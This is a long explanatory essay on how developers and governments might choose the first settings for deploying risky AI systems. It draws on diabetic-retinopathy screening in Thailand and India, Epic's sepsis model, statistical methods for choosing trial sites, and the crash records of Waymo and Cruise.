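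If 10 million people use an agent once a day and one use in 10,000 goes badly wrong, 1,000 people a day have a serious problem. Some will be strangers who received a message or an order that nobody meant to send, and because they aren't subscribers, they can't protect themselves by cancelling. OpenAI released Dots in stages, but it chose the first users by what they paid. That limits how many people are exposed at first, but it doesn't favour those who would gain most or give the agent less power over users' accounts.

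A developer could first offer the same technology to a few thousand people who find screens difficult to use because they are blind or have a severe tremor. The agent could read messages and draft replies, but it couldn't spend money or write to anyone the user hadn't approved. These users would gain much more than the average subscriber, and a support worker could call each of them every week. But the developer would earn very little, and a rival could sign up millions of people in the meantime.

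### Why developers can prefer the wrong setting

A developer's profit can differ from the good a deployment does because customers pay according to what they can afford and much of the harm falls on people the developer doesn't compensate. The table gives an invented example in millions of dollars a year.

| | Niche | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit over the baseline | 5 | 6 |
| Running cost | 2 | 2 |
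| Expected harm | 0.5 | 4 |
| Net gain to society | 2.5 | 0 |
| Payments from customers | 1 | 5 |
| Harm the developer pays for | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Developer's profit | −1.1 | 2.5 |
| Profit if it pays for all harm | −1.5 | −1 |
| Profit if the government spends 3 in the niche | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Profit with both policies | 1.5 | −1 |

Without either policy, the developer chooses the commercial market, although society gains nothing from it. If the developer has to pay for all the harm it causes, it no longer launches in the market, but it doesn't launch in the niche either. Government purchases alone make the niche profitable, but still less profitable than the market. In this example, the developer chooses the niche only when both policies are in place.

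The developer would be right to prefer the commercial market if the expected harm there were 0.5 instead of 4, because society would then gain 3.5, more than it would from the niche. Early profits from the market might also pay for a better system that later reaches people in need. A government should therefore ask for evidence of harm to outsiders, or of a benefit that people can't pay for, before it tries to change where a developer starts.

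A trial in a new niche is also worth more to the public than to the developer because it produces knowledge that others can use. The developer pays for the trial, but if the system works, competitors can use that finding for free. The developer therefore has less incentive to run the trial than its public value would justify, and even less to publish a bad result.

### What governments can do

Ashford and Hall (2018) point out that early supporters of niche management rejected using regulation to bring about disruptive change, although some had earlier recognised that regulation could redirect technology. Governments probably need several tools for risky AI, because the obstacles in the niche differ from the temptations in the market.

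**Procurement** is the most direct approach. A health ministry can buy eye screening for the places that need it, as Rwanda did with blood. If it pays for each person who gets a readable result after two years without an examination, rather than for each camera installed, the developer has a reason to find those people. Public buyers don't always put need first. The Medicare pilot described earlier is also a public purchase of AI, and its purpose is to cut spending.

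Ordinary procurement requires a product that already exists. With an **advance purchase commitment**, a government promises to buy a future product at a set price if it meets a set standard. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in poor countries. The sums might be much smaller for an AI developer. If a system costs $10 million to develop and has a 50% chance of working, the developer must earn more than $20 million above running costs when it works to expect a profit. A promise to buy three million screenings at $8 above cost would provide $24 million, and the government would pay nothing if the system failed.

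The standard is harder to write for software than for a vaccine, because the developer can change the product every month. It should specify results in patients from the intended setting and require the product to keep achieving them after each update. Otherwise the government may be committed to a product that no longer meets the standard.

**Liability** changes the other column of the table, because a setting with high exposure becomes less profitable if developers have to compensate everyone a system harms, including bystanders. Courts can make a developer pay only if the victim can find out what caused the harm and the developer has the money, so requiring insurance makes liability more useful. The San Jose community required it by contract. But liability won't deter the over-optimistic developer whom Guerreiro and colleagues describe, and an insurer with little data may charge too much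 or too little.

A government can also decide which settings to open first. Japan has done this with driverless shuttles in depopulated areas, where bus companies are short of drivers and passengers. Since April 2023, its traffic law has allowed driverless services with permission from the prefecture's public safety commission. One condition is that the service must improve convenience or welfare for local residents, and the commission must ask the mayor's opinion.

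The first such service, in the town of Eiheiji, ran small carts along about two kilometres of a former railway line at up to 12 km/h, with one person supervising up to three carts remotely. In October 2023 a cart hit a bicycle at low speed. Nobody was hurt, but the operator suspended the service for more than four months while it dealt with the fault. A city that depended on such carts would have found it very hard to stop them for that long.

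The drawback of these limits is that a two-kilometre route carries few passengers and earns little. Schot and colleagues advise planning what will follow a trial before it begins, which in a town like this means agreeing who will pay for the carts once the trial money runs out. They also recommend keeping a store of knowledge from each trial so that the next town doesn't start from nothing. In the Netherlands in the late 1990s, Shell took part in most of the solar-panel projects and carried lessons from one to the next. Where competing shuttle companies have reasons to keep their lessons secret, the government can make sharing them a condition of the subsidy.

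## Pick a setting whose results can be measured and will carry over

A developer learns from a first setting only if someone can tell when the AI was wrong. Those lessons apply elsewhere only if the AI will behave there much as it did in the first setting. A setting can offer a large benefit at low exposure and still meet neither condition, so the developer and the host should check both before launch.

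### Knowing when the AI was wrong

Ground truth is a trustworthy record of what was correct, used to check the AI's outputs. Chess provides it automatically because every game ends in a result. In eye screening, someone has to pay a specialist to establish it by examining the patient or the photographs.

The record must include the people the AI cleared. Suppose the rural clinics in the invented example send everyone the AI flags to a specialist and send everyone else home. The clinics' records will then contain only the cases the AI found, so the AI will appear to find 100% of cases, whether it really finds 87% or 50%. Some of the missed patients will come back when their sight fails, but that could take years, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the software.

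When an outcome is delayed, evaluators can measure an earlier sign instead. For example, a specialist can grade the same eye photographs as the AI within days. This shows whether the AI read them correctly, but not whether patients kept their sight.

Missing follow-up is harder to fix. Suppose the clinics refer 100 people with the disease and later reach 60 of them by phone, of whom 45 have had treatment. That is 75% of the people reached, but the figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. If the other 40 moved away to find work or couldn't afford the bus to the hospital, the true figure is probably near the bottom of that range.

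High-need sites often have little ground truth, few long-term records and little follow-up, because the staff shortages that make AI useful there also make it hard to check. Thailand has about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. According to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, half of these specialists practise in Bangkok, while most patients live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually work. The Penda trial in Nairobi used research assistants to phone patients, which few small clinics could afford. But a clinic without a specialist can send a sample of its retinal photographs to one elsewhere to check.

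Easy markets can lack ground truth too. The developer of a personal agent can count the customers who cancel, but not the purchases and emails that the agent got wrong without anyone noticing.

### How many people to check

The eye-screening AI has a sensitivity of 87% if it is sound, meaning that it finds 87% of the people who have the disease, and 50% if it is flawed. To tell which version they have, the clinics can ask specialists to grade everyone's photographs, without seeing the AI's results, until they have found 20 people with the disease. The AI passes if it flagged at least 15 of the 20. With a sensitivity of *s*, its chance of passing is

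$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=15}^{20} \binom{20}{k} s^{k} (1-s)^{20-k}$$

This comes to 96% for the sound version and 2% for the flawed one. The number of people to check is 20 divided by the share who have the disease.

| | Rural clinics | City chain |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the disease | 8% | 3% |
| People to check, on average | 250 | 667 |
| Time to screen that many | about three weeks | two or three days |

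The city fills its quota sooner because it sees more patients, but it needs well over twice as many gradings. If specialists' time is the scarce resource, this favours the rural clinics.

A test this small can detect only a large flaw. An AI with a sensitivity of 75% would pass 62% of the time. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 75% from one of 87%, with about a one-in-20 chance of error either way, takes roughly 110 people with the disease. Finding that many means checking nearly 1,400 people in the clinics, compared with about 3,700 in the city.

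The test can also miss a flaw that affects only some patients. If sensitivity is 50% on one make of camera and 87% on three others, and each make takes a quarter of the photographs, the average is 78%, so the AI will probably pass. To rule this out, the clinics need 20 cases for each make, or about 1,000 people.

### Errors in the ground truth

Specialists make mistakes when they grade cases, and where a disease is rare, even a few mistakes can make the test results misleading. Suppose the specialists recognise every real case but wrongly mark 2% of healthy people as diseased. Among 250 people in the rural clinics, they add about five false cases to the 20 real ones. A sound AI correctly clears most of those five, but the test counts each as a miss. For an AI that detects 87% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, measured sensitivity falls to about 73%. In the city, the specialists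 add 13 false cases and measured sensitivity falls to 57%, so a sound AI looks much like the flawed one.

Real data show the same effect. Wang (2024) estimated that correcting human graders' errors raised the measured sensitivity of an eye-screening AI by 12.5%, although only a small percentage of the labels were wrong.

A common remedy is to have several specialists grade each photograph and settle their disagreements. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) used grades settled this way to test Google's eye-screening AI at nine Thai clinics. The AI found 91.4% of the sight-threatening cases. Regional retina specialists, who checked every image as a safety measure, found 84.8%. If the trial had treated the regional specialists' readings as the correct answers, it would have counted some of the AI's correct readings as errors.

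### When results can be reweighted

Two places seldom have the same mix of patients. If the AI works equally well on each kind of patient in both, a decision-maker can predict its results in the second place by reweighting those from the first:

$$s_{\text{new}} = \sum_{g} w_g\, s_g$$

Here *s*<sub>g</sub> is the sensitivity measured in group *g* in the first setting, and *w*<sub>g</sub> is that group's share of cases in the new setting. Suppose the AI finds 90% of cases in people under 60 and 80% in older people. In the first setting, 70% of cases are in the younger group, so the overall sensitivity is 87%. In a town where only 30% of cases are in the younger group, it should be 83%.

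Reweighting works under two conditions. Every group in the new setting must appear in the first setting often enough to measure the AI's performance on it. The AI must also perform equally well on the same kind of patient in both places, which it won't if one clinic photographs 70-year-olds in a dark room and the other in a bright one. When effects on similar people vary from site to site, reweighting alone isn't enough and some extrapolation is unavoidable, as Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem*.

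*Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes a case that meets neither condition. Researchers in Singapore developed an AI using photographs of eyes whose pupils had been widened with drops. In India, field workers went door to door and photographed eyes with handheld cameras, without using drops. On images from 11,199 people, the AI found 63% of the eyes that needed a referral, and only 30% of the eyes it flagged needed one. Reweighting results from photographs taken with drops by age or severity could not have predicted this. A driverless car can have the same problem when it moves to a new kind of road.

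Before choosing a first setting, the developer can list the conditions at the places it hopes to serve later, such as cameras, lighting, internet speed and staff training, and check which ones a candidate setting lacks. It may be able to add some of them at little cost, for example by lending one clinic a handheld camera for a month.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

The best-known example of missing conditions, now several years old, is Google's AI for screening people with diabetes in Thailand. The country aimed to screen 60% of them each year, but nurses had to send photographs to distant specialists, and results could take ten weeks. The AI was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could return a result in under ten minutes.

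For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used Google's medical AI to screen patients. The developers had trained the AI on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones. With nurses photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (*MIT Technology Review*). The clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The software also had to upload each image, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse complained of screening only ten people in the first two hours, although patients had been queuing since early morning.

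During the study, the team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed unreadable images alongside the patient's records before anyone made a referral. This spared some patients an unnecessary trip (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

The AI's accuracy was much less of a problem than the clinics' routine. The trial by Raumviboonsuk and colleagues, which ran from December 2018 to March 2020, included 7,651 patients and found the 91.4% sensitivity described above. The laboratory tests had predicted fairly well how accurately the AI would read a good photograph, but they hadn't shown how often a clinic could produce one. This gap is common in the field. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which about 31 studies from poorer countries left unreadable images out of their results.

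Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked the system after it had served more than 600,000 patients at Aravind Eye Hospital. Specialists graded images from a random sample of 4,537 patients, and the AI's sensitivity for severe disease was 97%. It had graded the severe cases it missed as moderate, so it still identified those patients as having the disease. Any host with a large archive of images can use this method, since fewer than one patient in 100 needs a second reading. Google and its partners now aim to provide six million free screenings in India and Thailand over ten years, about one million of them in Thailand, according to Nation Thailand's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* (2025).

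One product's success is poor evidence that a rival product will succeed. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that sensitivity ranged from 60% to 98% among several eye-screening AIs tried for India's public health service.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals switched it on. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Its AUROC was 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% in Epic's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.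 The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, so random guessing would get 50%.

Part of the gap arose because Epic used billing codes alone to label sepsis cases, a method one of the researchers called imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis may have come from the doctor's judgment. The Michigan team removed scores that came after a clinician had acted.

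University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. Those hospitals probably had the most to gain from a good warning.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The second version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, while the first scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. The 2021 result is therefore out of date for Epic's current model, although more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest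 performance* reports on a later review of 22 outside studies, in which the sepsis model averaged 0.65. Epic replied that most of those studies covered its first-generation models.

The new version's results still vary a good deal between hospitals. Staff see an alert when a patient's score passes a cut-off, and the cut-off that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Michigan would have caught far fewer cases with Emory's cut-off. All four hospital systems had tuned the model first, so the study can't show how it performs without tuning.

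The results also depend on which patients the figures leave out. Without a blood count, the model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. An alert that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues found that the score depends heavily on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), they ran the new version at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing its predictions to clinicians. It scored 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 under three standard definitions. Under the definition that gave 0.89, which the hospitals had used to train the model, it scored only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The overall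 score was higher because two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and they were easy to rank because very few of them had sepsis. A hospital that wants alerts mainly for admitted patients should expect a score closer to 0.75.

A silent trial like this exposes no patient to the AI's mistakes. It also keeps the alerts from affecting the diagnoses they're scored against. Some definitions of sepsis require that a doctor ordered antibiotics and a culture, so an alert that prompts those orders can help a patient meet the definition. Wong and colleagues warn that this may have inflated their results, although the sepsis rate at their sites didn't change noticeably. A silent trial can't show whether staff would act on the alerts, so a host still needs to run a live trial afterwards.

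### Why early sites can mislead

The places that adopt a system first are rarely typical. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) analyses 111 randomised trials in which the company Opower gave American households information to help them save energy. The trials covered 8.6 million households. Predictions from the first ten sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101, even though Allcott had detailed data on the households.

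One reason was that utilities in environmentally minded areas were more likely to join, and their customers responded more. Another was that utilities began with the households that used the most energy, so the effect shrank as they expanded to others. According to the abstract, predictions can stay biased "even after many replications". Similarly, a developer that runs 50 trials in enthusiastic hospitals could measure its system's performance there very precisely and still mispredict how it will perform in other hospitals.

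A developer can measure only the differences between sites that it has thought of. The World Bank notes that a trial site may have unusually close social networks or skilled people, and that researchers struggle to measure every such trait. At a clinic, the trait might be one nurse who likes computers. The developer can at least record which sites it approached, which refused and why, and pay a few reluctant ones to take part.

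### Choosing sites that are informative about others

Two recent methods for choosing trial sites take into account the later decisions that the trials will inform. Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, identify the places where someone will have to decide whether to adopt a programme, then choose the trials that would most improve those decisions. Their example is training in mobile banking for migrant workers and their families in South Asia. A site is a pair of districts, one where the migrants come from and one where they work, and there are hundreds of pairs.

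The method uses an earlier trial, an economic model and the similarity between sites to estimate how the programme's effect might vary among them. It then calculates how much a trial at each candidate site would improve later decisions, on average. The best sites are fairly typical ones where the programme's value is in real doubt. Testing where the programme looks most promising and assuming the same result elsewhere can leave people worse off than running no new trial. Testing at one random site and making the same decision everywhere brings almost no benefit. These comparisons rely on the researchers' assumptions about how effects vary, so the gains could be smaller in practice.

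Montiel Olea and colleagues need less prior knowledge. They ask only for a limit on how much the effect could differ between any two sites, and then choose the test sites that solve

$$\min_{S} \sum_{j} \min_{i \in S} C_{ij}$$

*S* is the set of test sites, and *C*<sub>ij</sub> is the largest plausible difference between test site *i* and later site *j*. The method matches each later site to the most similar test site and chooses *S* to minimize the total of these differences. This is the k-median problem, which planners also solve to place warehouses near customers.

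Suppose a developer can test its eye-screening AI at two of five places, which differ mainly in the share of their photographs that are readable: a university hospital (98%), the city chain (95%), a group of town clinics (91%), the rural clinics (78%) and an island clinic (74%). Assume that each percentage point of difference in readable photographs could change the AI's performance by up to one point, and that there is no gap between the AI's test results at a site and its performance there.

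| Test sites | Gaps for the other three | Total |
|---|---|---|
| City and rural | Hospital 3, town 4, island 4 | 11 |
| Hospital and rural | City 3, town 7, island 4 | 14 |
| Town and rural | Hospital 7, city 4, island 4 | 15 |
| Hospital and city | Town 4, rural 17, island 21 | 42 |
| Rural and island | Hospital 20, city 17, town 13 | 50 |

The two most convenient sites make a poor pair, and so do the two neediest. The city and the island also total 11, so the developer can break the tie by choosing whichever of the two remote sites has better records or more patients. If it could run only one test, the best site would be the town clinics, which aren't in the best pair. It should therefore decide how many sites it can test before it picks the first.

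The method has a proven guarantee only if the possible gap between every two sites is more than about 1.25 times the standard error of a trial's estimate (how much the estimate would vary by chance). With 20 diseased patients per site, the standard error for a sound AI is about 7.5 points, so every gap would have to exceed about nine points, and several in the example are much smaller. The developer could still use the pair, but it should combine results from similar sites rather than rely only on the nearest one.

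The two methods can disagree. Among the 820 possible pairs of 41 migration routes in Bangladesh, the pair that Gechter and colleagues' method selected ranked 455th by the k-median measure. But its total gap was only 17% above the lowest possible. More than half of all pairs were therefore within 17% of the best, so avoiding a bad pair probably matters more than finding the best one.

A formal method can also do worse than chance. In *AExGym* (2024), a set of tests for experimental designs, random selection did better than an established technique called D-optimal design at predicting whether a programme would help or harm at untested sites. The best site also depends on what is already known. *From Local to Global* (2019) recommends that researchers who already have some trials, and want to learn how effects vary, test next at the site least like the earlier ones. In the example, a developer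 that had tested only in the town clinics would test next on the island.

These methods choose sites by how informative they are and don't account for safety, so the developer should first remove any candidate with too much exposure or no way to obtain ground truth. Montiel Olea and colleagues list possible test sites separately from the places that will use the results, so the island can stay on the second list even if it is unsuitable for testing. If the city and the rural clinics are the test sites, specialists would have to grade photographs of about 917 people to find 20 cases at each site.

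## Decide how hard the first setting should be: the record of driverless cars

A developer of driverless taxis can start on wide suburban roads, where the software will make fewer mistakes, or in a crowded city centre, where it will meet a difficult situation every few minutes. Two American companies made opposite choices. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then in San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. Cruise, the General Motors company that bought Voyage, drove nearly all of its first million driverless miles in San Francisco.

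Waymo now operates in 15 metropolitan areas, while Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023. The crash figures and Waymo's recent trouble on freeways make it harder to conclude from this that starting in an easy setting worked better.

### Waymo's reasons for choosing Phoenix

One day in 2016, Chris Ludwick of Waymo and several colleagues drove around Phoenix for eight hours, taking notes on roundabouts, construction zones and road laws. According to Tech Brew's *Why some robotaxi companies are looking for their Goldilocks cities*, they wanted a city that was fairly challenging but not impossible. Phoenix had 45 mph boulevards with three lanes each way, where cars turn left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. It also had new roads, friendly regulators, no snow, and far fewer pedestrians and cyclists than older cities. Ludwick said this mix let Waymo solve some of the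 hardest problems without having to solve all of them before selling rides.

Phoenix was easy mainly because it lacked crowds and bad weather. Even so, Waymo took more than three years after its first rides for ordinary customers, in 2017, to open a fully driverless service to the public.

Starting in the Phoenix suburbs made it hard for Waymo to make money. Full Stack Economics' *This map perfectly explains why Waymo hasn't expanded faster* observed that after nearly five years Waymo still served only a small part of the Phoenix area. Almost everyone in the suburbs owns a car, so the taxis spent a lot of time waiting and often drove a long way to the next customer. People do take taxis to airports and city centres, but those were the hardest places for the software to drive.

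Suppose, for illustration, that a taxi costs $150 a day to run and earns $15 a ride. With 25 rides a day in a city centre it makes $225, but with eight in a suburb it loses $30. Suburban Phoenix was an easy market in that the driving was simple and the rules were permissive, but it had too few paying customers.

Waymo's mileage fits this account. Its cars drove about 450,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2022, 6.5 million in 2023 and 20.9 million in 2024. The growth came after Waymo extended its service to downtown Phoenix and began testing at the airport, though the company was also buying cars and improving its software.

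### Cruise's reasons for choosing San Francisco

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, argued that a hard city improves the software faster. He explained in Government Technology that engineers get more examples to work on when cars often have to pass double-parked vehicles, deal with ambulances or get through construction. Crowe (2021) reports in *How Waymo handles autonomous driving in SF* that Vogt also claimed a company that tests in the hardest places first will be able to expand sooner.

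The first part of the argument is sound. If a double-parked truck blocks the lane once every two miles in San Francisco and once every 100 miles in a suburb, collecting 10,000 examples takes 20,000 miles in the city and a million in the suburb. But a car can collect them with a safety driver on board, so Vogt's argument supports testing in a hard city more strongly than it supports removing the safety driver there first.

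Cruise also said it had chosen San Francisco because safer driving was most urgent there. It completed its first million driverless miles in February 2023, after 15 months, with 36 collisions and one reported injury. Researchers had tracked human ride-hail drivers in the city over 5.6 million miles. Cruise calculated that, compared with those drivers, its cars had 54% fewer collisions and 73% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury.

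In August 2023 Cruise and Waymo both won permission to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco. Soon afterwards, following several widely reported incidents, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet there, and Cruise did so, according to Mission Local (2023). In October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged them and probably made their injuries worse. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide.

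### Why two companies are not a controlled comparison

Cruise and Waymo both had cars driving in San Francisco without safety drivers in 2023, and Waymo's seem to have crashed less. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, read the reports of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Cruise's driverless cars had 32 such crashes in San Francisco, nearly all in 2023. Waymo's had six there that year, or 2.4 per million miles.

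Cruise didn't publish enough mileage data to calculate its crash rate. To match Waymo's rate, it would have needed to drive about 13 million miles in the city, but in early 2023 it expected to reach only two million by the middle of the year. Cruise's rate was therefore probably a good deal higher, although Waymo's rate is uncertain because it is based on only six crashes.

Waymo's start in Phoenix may not explain the gap between it and Cruise. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and had tested its cars in 13 states, so its easy start followed a lot of practice in harder places. The two companies also had different sensors, software and managers, and Cruise was expanding quickly when its troubles began. Some of the damage to Cruise came from its conduct after the October crash, which federal regulators found it had failed to report fully. A company that had started in a quiet suburb could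 have made the same mistake.

Chance also played a part, since another driver caused the first impact. If that driver had braked in time, Cruise might have lasted longer, and the comparison with Waymo would look different.

Starting in Arizona does not guarantee success. In 2018 a test vehicle from a third company, Uber, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues count that crash as one of the two that were enough to shut down driverless programmes.

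### The gain per mile in easy and hard cities

Waymo's record across several cities is more informative because the company, the cars and most of the software are the same. Its safety figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The table shows injury crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| City | Miles (millions) | Human drivers | Waymo | Crashes avoided per million miles | Crashes avoided in total |
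|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 | 1.39 | 128 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 6.04 | 498 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 | 1.63 | 109 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 2.73 | 58 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 | 5.63 | 49 |

Waymo's cars avoid 4.3 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 59% of the crashes avoided. The gain is larger there because human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile as in Phoenix, while Waymo's cars have about 20% more. As with the rural clinics, most of the benefit comes from the poor baseline.

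Starting in a hard city makes sense only once the system is good. Suppose an immature system has 1.5 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 9 in San Francisco. It would prevent about half a crash per million miles in Phoenix but cause more than two extra in San Francisco. A developer whose software loses its advantage in traffic should start in the easier city, even if a better version would do more good in the harder one.

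Waymo's figures for human drivers are estimates. Waymo starts with police records for each county, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, and corrects for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The figures aren't adjusted for the time of day, and they are an average over all drivers, including drunk and tired ones. Waymo says it found no public data good enough for a comparison with taxi drivers, whom its cars are more likely to replace.

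### Why the insurers' figures rank the cities differently

Teoh and colleagues also found that, over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin.

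The Austin figure means very little, because Waymo had only two such crashes there in 0.56 million miles. With just one, the result would have been 48% fewer crashes. The San Francisco figure is harder to dismiss because it is based on 25 crashes in 16 million miles, and it appears to contradict Waymo's own figure.

| Crashes per million miles | Phoenix: human | Phoenix: Waymo | Phoenix: gain | San Francisco: human | San Francisco: Waymo | San Francisco: gain |
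|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes, Waymo's figures | 1.95 | 0.56 | 1.39 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 6.04 |
| Injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues | 1.33 | 0.25 | 1.08 | 1.27 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| Police-reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues | 4.63 | 1.10 | 3.53 | 2.40 | 1.56 | 0.84 |

Both sources show that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than human drivers in both cities. Their figures for Waymo's cars are also fairly close, except that Teoh and colleagues left out many minor injuries, such as when someone complained of pain but left the scene. The largest disagreement is about human drivers in San Francisco.

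Removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes makes the reason clearer. It lowers the human rate in Phoenix from 1.95 to 1.33, the same rate Teoh and colleagues found, though the exact match is partly luck because the two sources cover different periods. In San Francisco, it lowers the rate from 6.71 only to about 4.6, still more than three times Teoh and colleagues' 1.27.

Geography probably explains most of the remaining difference. Waymo's figure describes the parts of San Francisco where its taxis drive most. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, which includes Oakland and other places around the bay, because federal mileage data are reported for that area. During those years, Waymo's driverless cars drove mainly in the city. The institute therefore compared taxis on some of the area's most crowded streets with people driving everywhere in the region, which makes the taxis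 look worse.

The police-reportable figures also exaggerate the gain in Phoenix, because Arizona requires a report when damage exceeds $300, while California's threshold is $1,000. Some minor collisions therefore count against human drivers in Phoenix but not in San Francisco.

Waymo's baseline is better for deciding where to deploy, because a taxi in downtown San Francisco replaces trips on those streets, not in Oakland. But Waymo has an interest in the result, and its figure of 6.71 relies on a statistical model and a national estimate of unreported crashes. The claim of a fourfold difference therefore deserves less confidence than the claim that Waymo's cars crash less. An outside team could test the fourfold difference by repeating the institute's method on San Francisco alone.

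Two other points apply to both sources. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 police-reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues attribute to driverless Waymos, so fewer people could be injured. That does reduce harm, but it doesn't mean the software drove better. If cheap taxis lead people to make more trips by car, a lower crash rate per mile may not mean fewer crashes.

### What carried over from Phoenix

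Waymo wrote *Cities, freeways, airports* when it had just begun driverless rides in San Francisco. It said that its years in the Phoenix suburbs had let it remove the safety driver in San Francisco about a year after increasing its testing there, and that its experience on San Francisco's dense streets was in turn helping it in downtown Phoenix.

The mileage is consistent with this. Waymo drove about 0.9 million driverless miles in Phoenix in its first three calendar years of public service there, and 16 million in its first three in San Francisco. Better software could explain the difference, but so could more money, more cars and more demand for taxis. The crash rates are stronger evidence. A system that had learned to drive only in suburbs should have had a far higher crash rate in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but Waymo's was only slightly higher.

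Some of what carried over probably had little to do with streets. A company that runs driverless taxis anywhere has to learn how to help a stranded passenger, recover a stuck car and investigate a crash. An easy city is a good place to learn this because staff have more time to deal with each problem.

Waymo also wrote, more broadly, that the basics of driving are much the same everywhere. Its example was construction zones, which it said any driver should be able to get through, whether in a truck on an interstate highway or in a car in San Francisco. Four years later, construction zones on freeways became one of the company's most serious problems.

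### Freeways

All the crash comparisons above exclude freeways. Waymo's driverless cars did not drive on them from 2021 to 2024, and its newer comparisons still cover only surface streets. By late 2026 Waymo offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

The first failures in the record happened in Phoenix, the city Waymo knew best. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road-safety regulator, describes six times on April 11 and 19, 2026, that cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo suspended all freeway driving the next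 day (American Bazaar, 2026).

In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software. The update made the cars better at detecting construction zones and slowed them down when they might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway rides on June 25.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more incidents between October 1 and November 6. Waymo released another update on November 6, and a few days later three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones.

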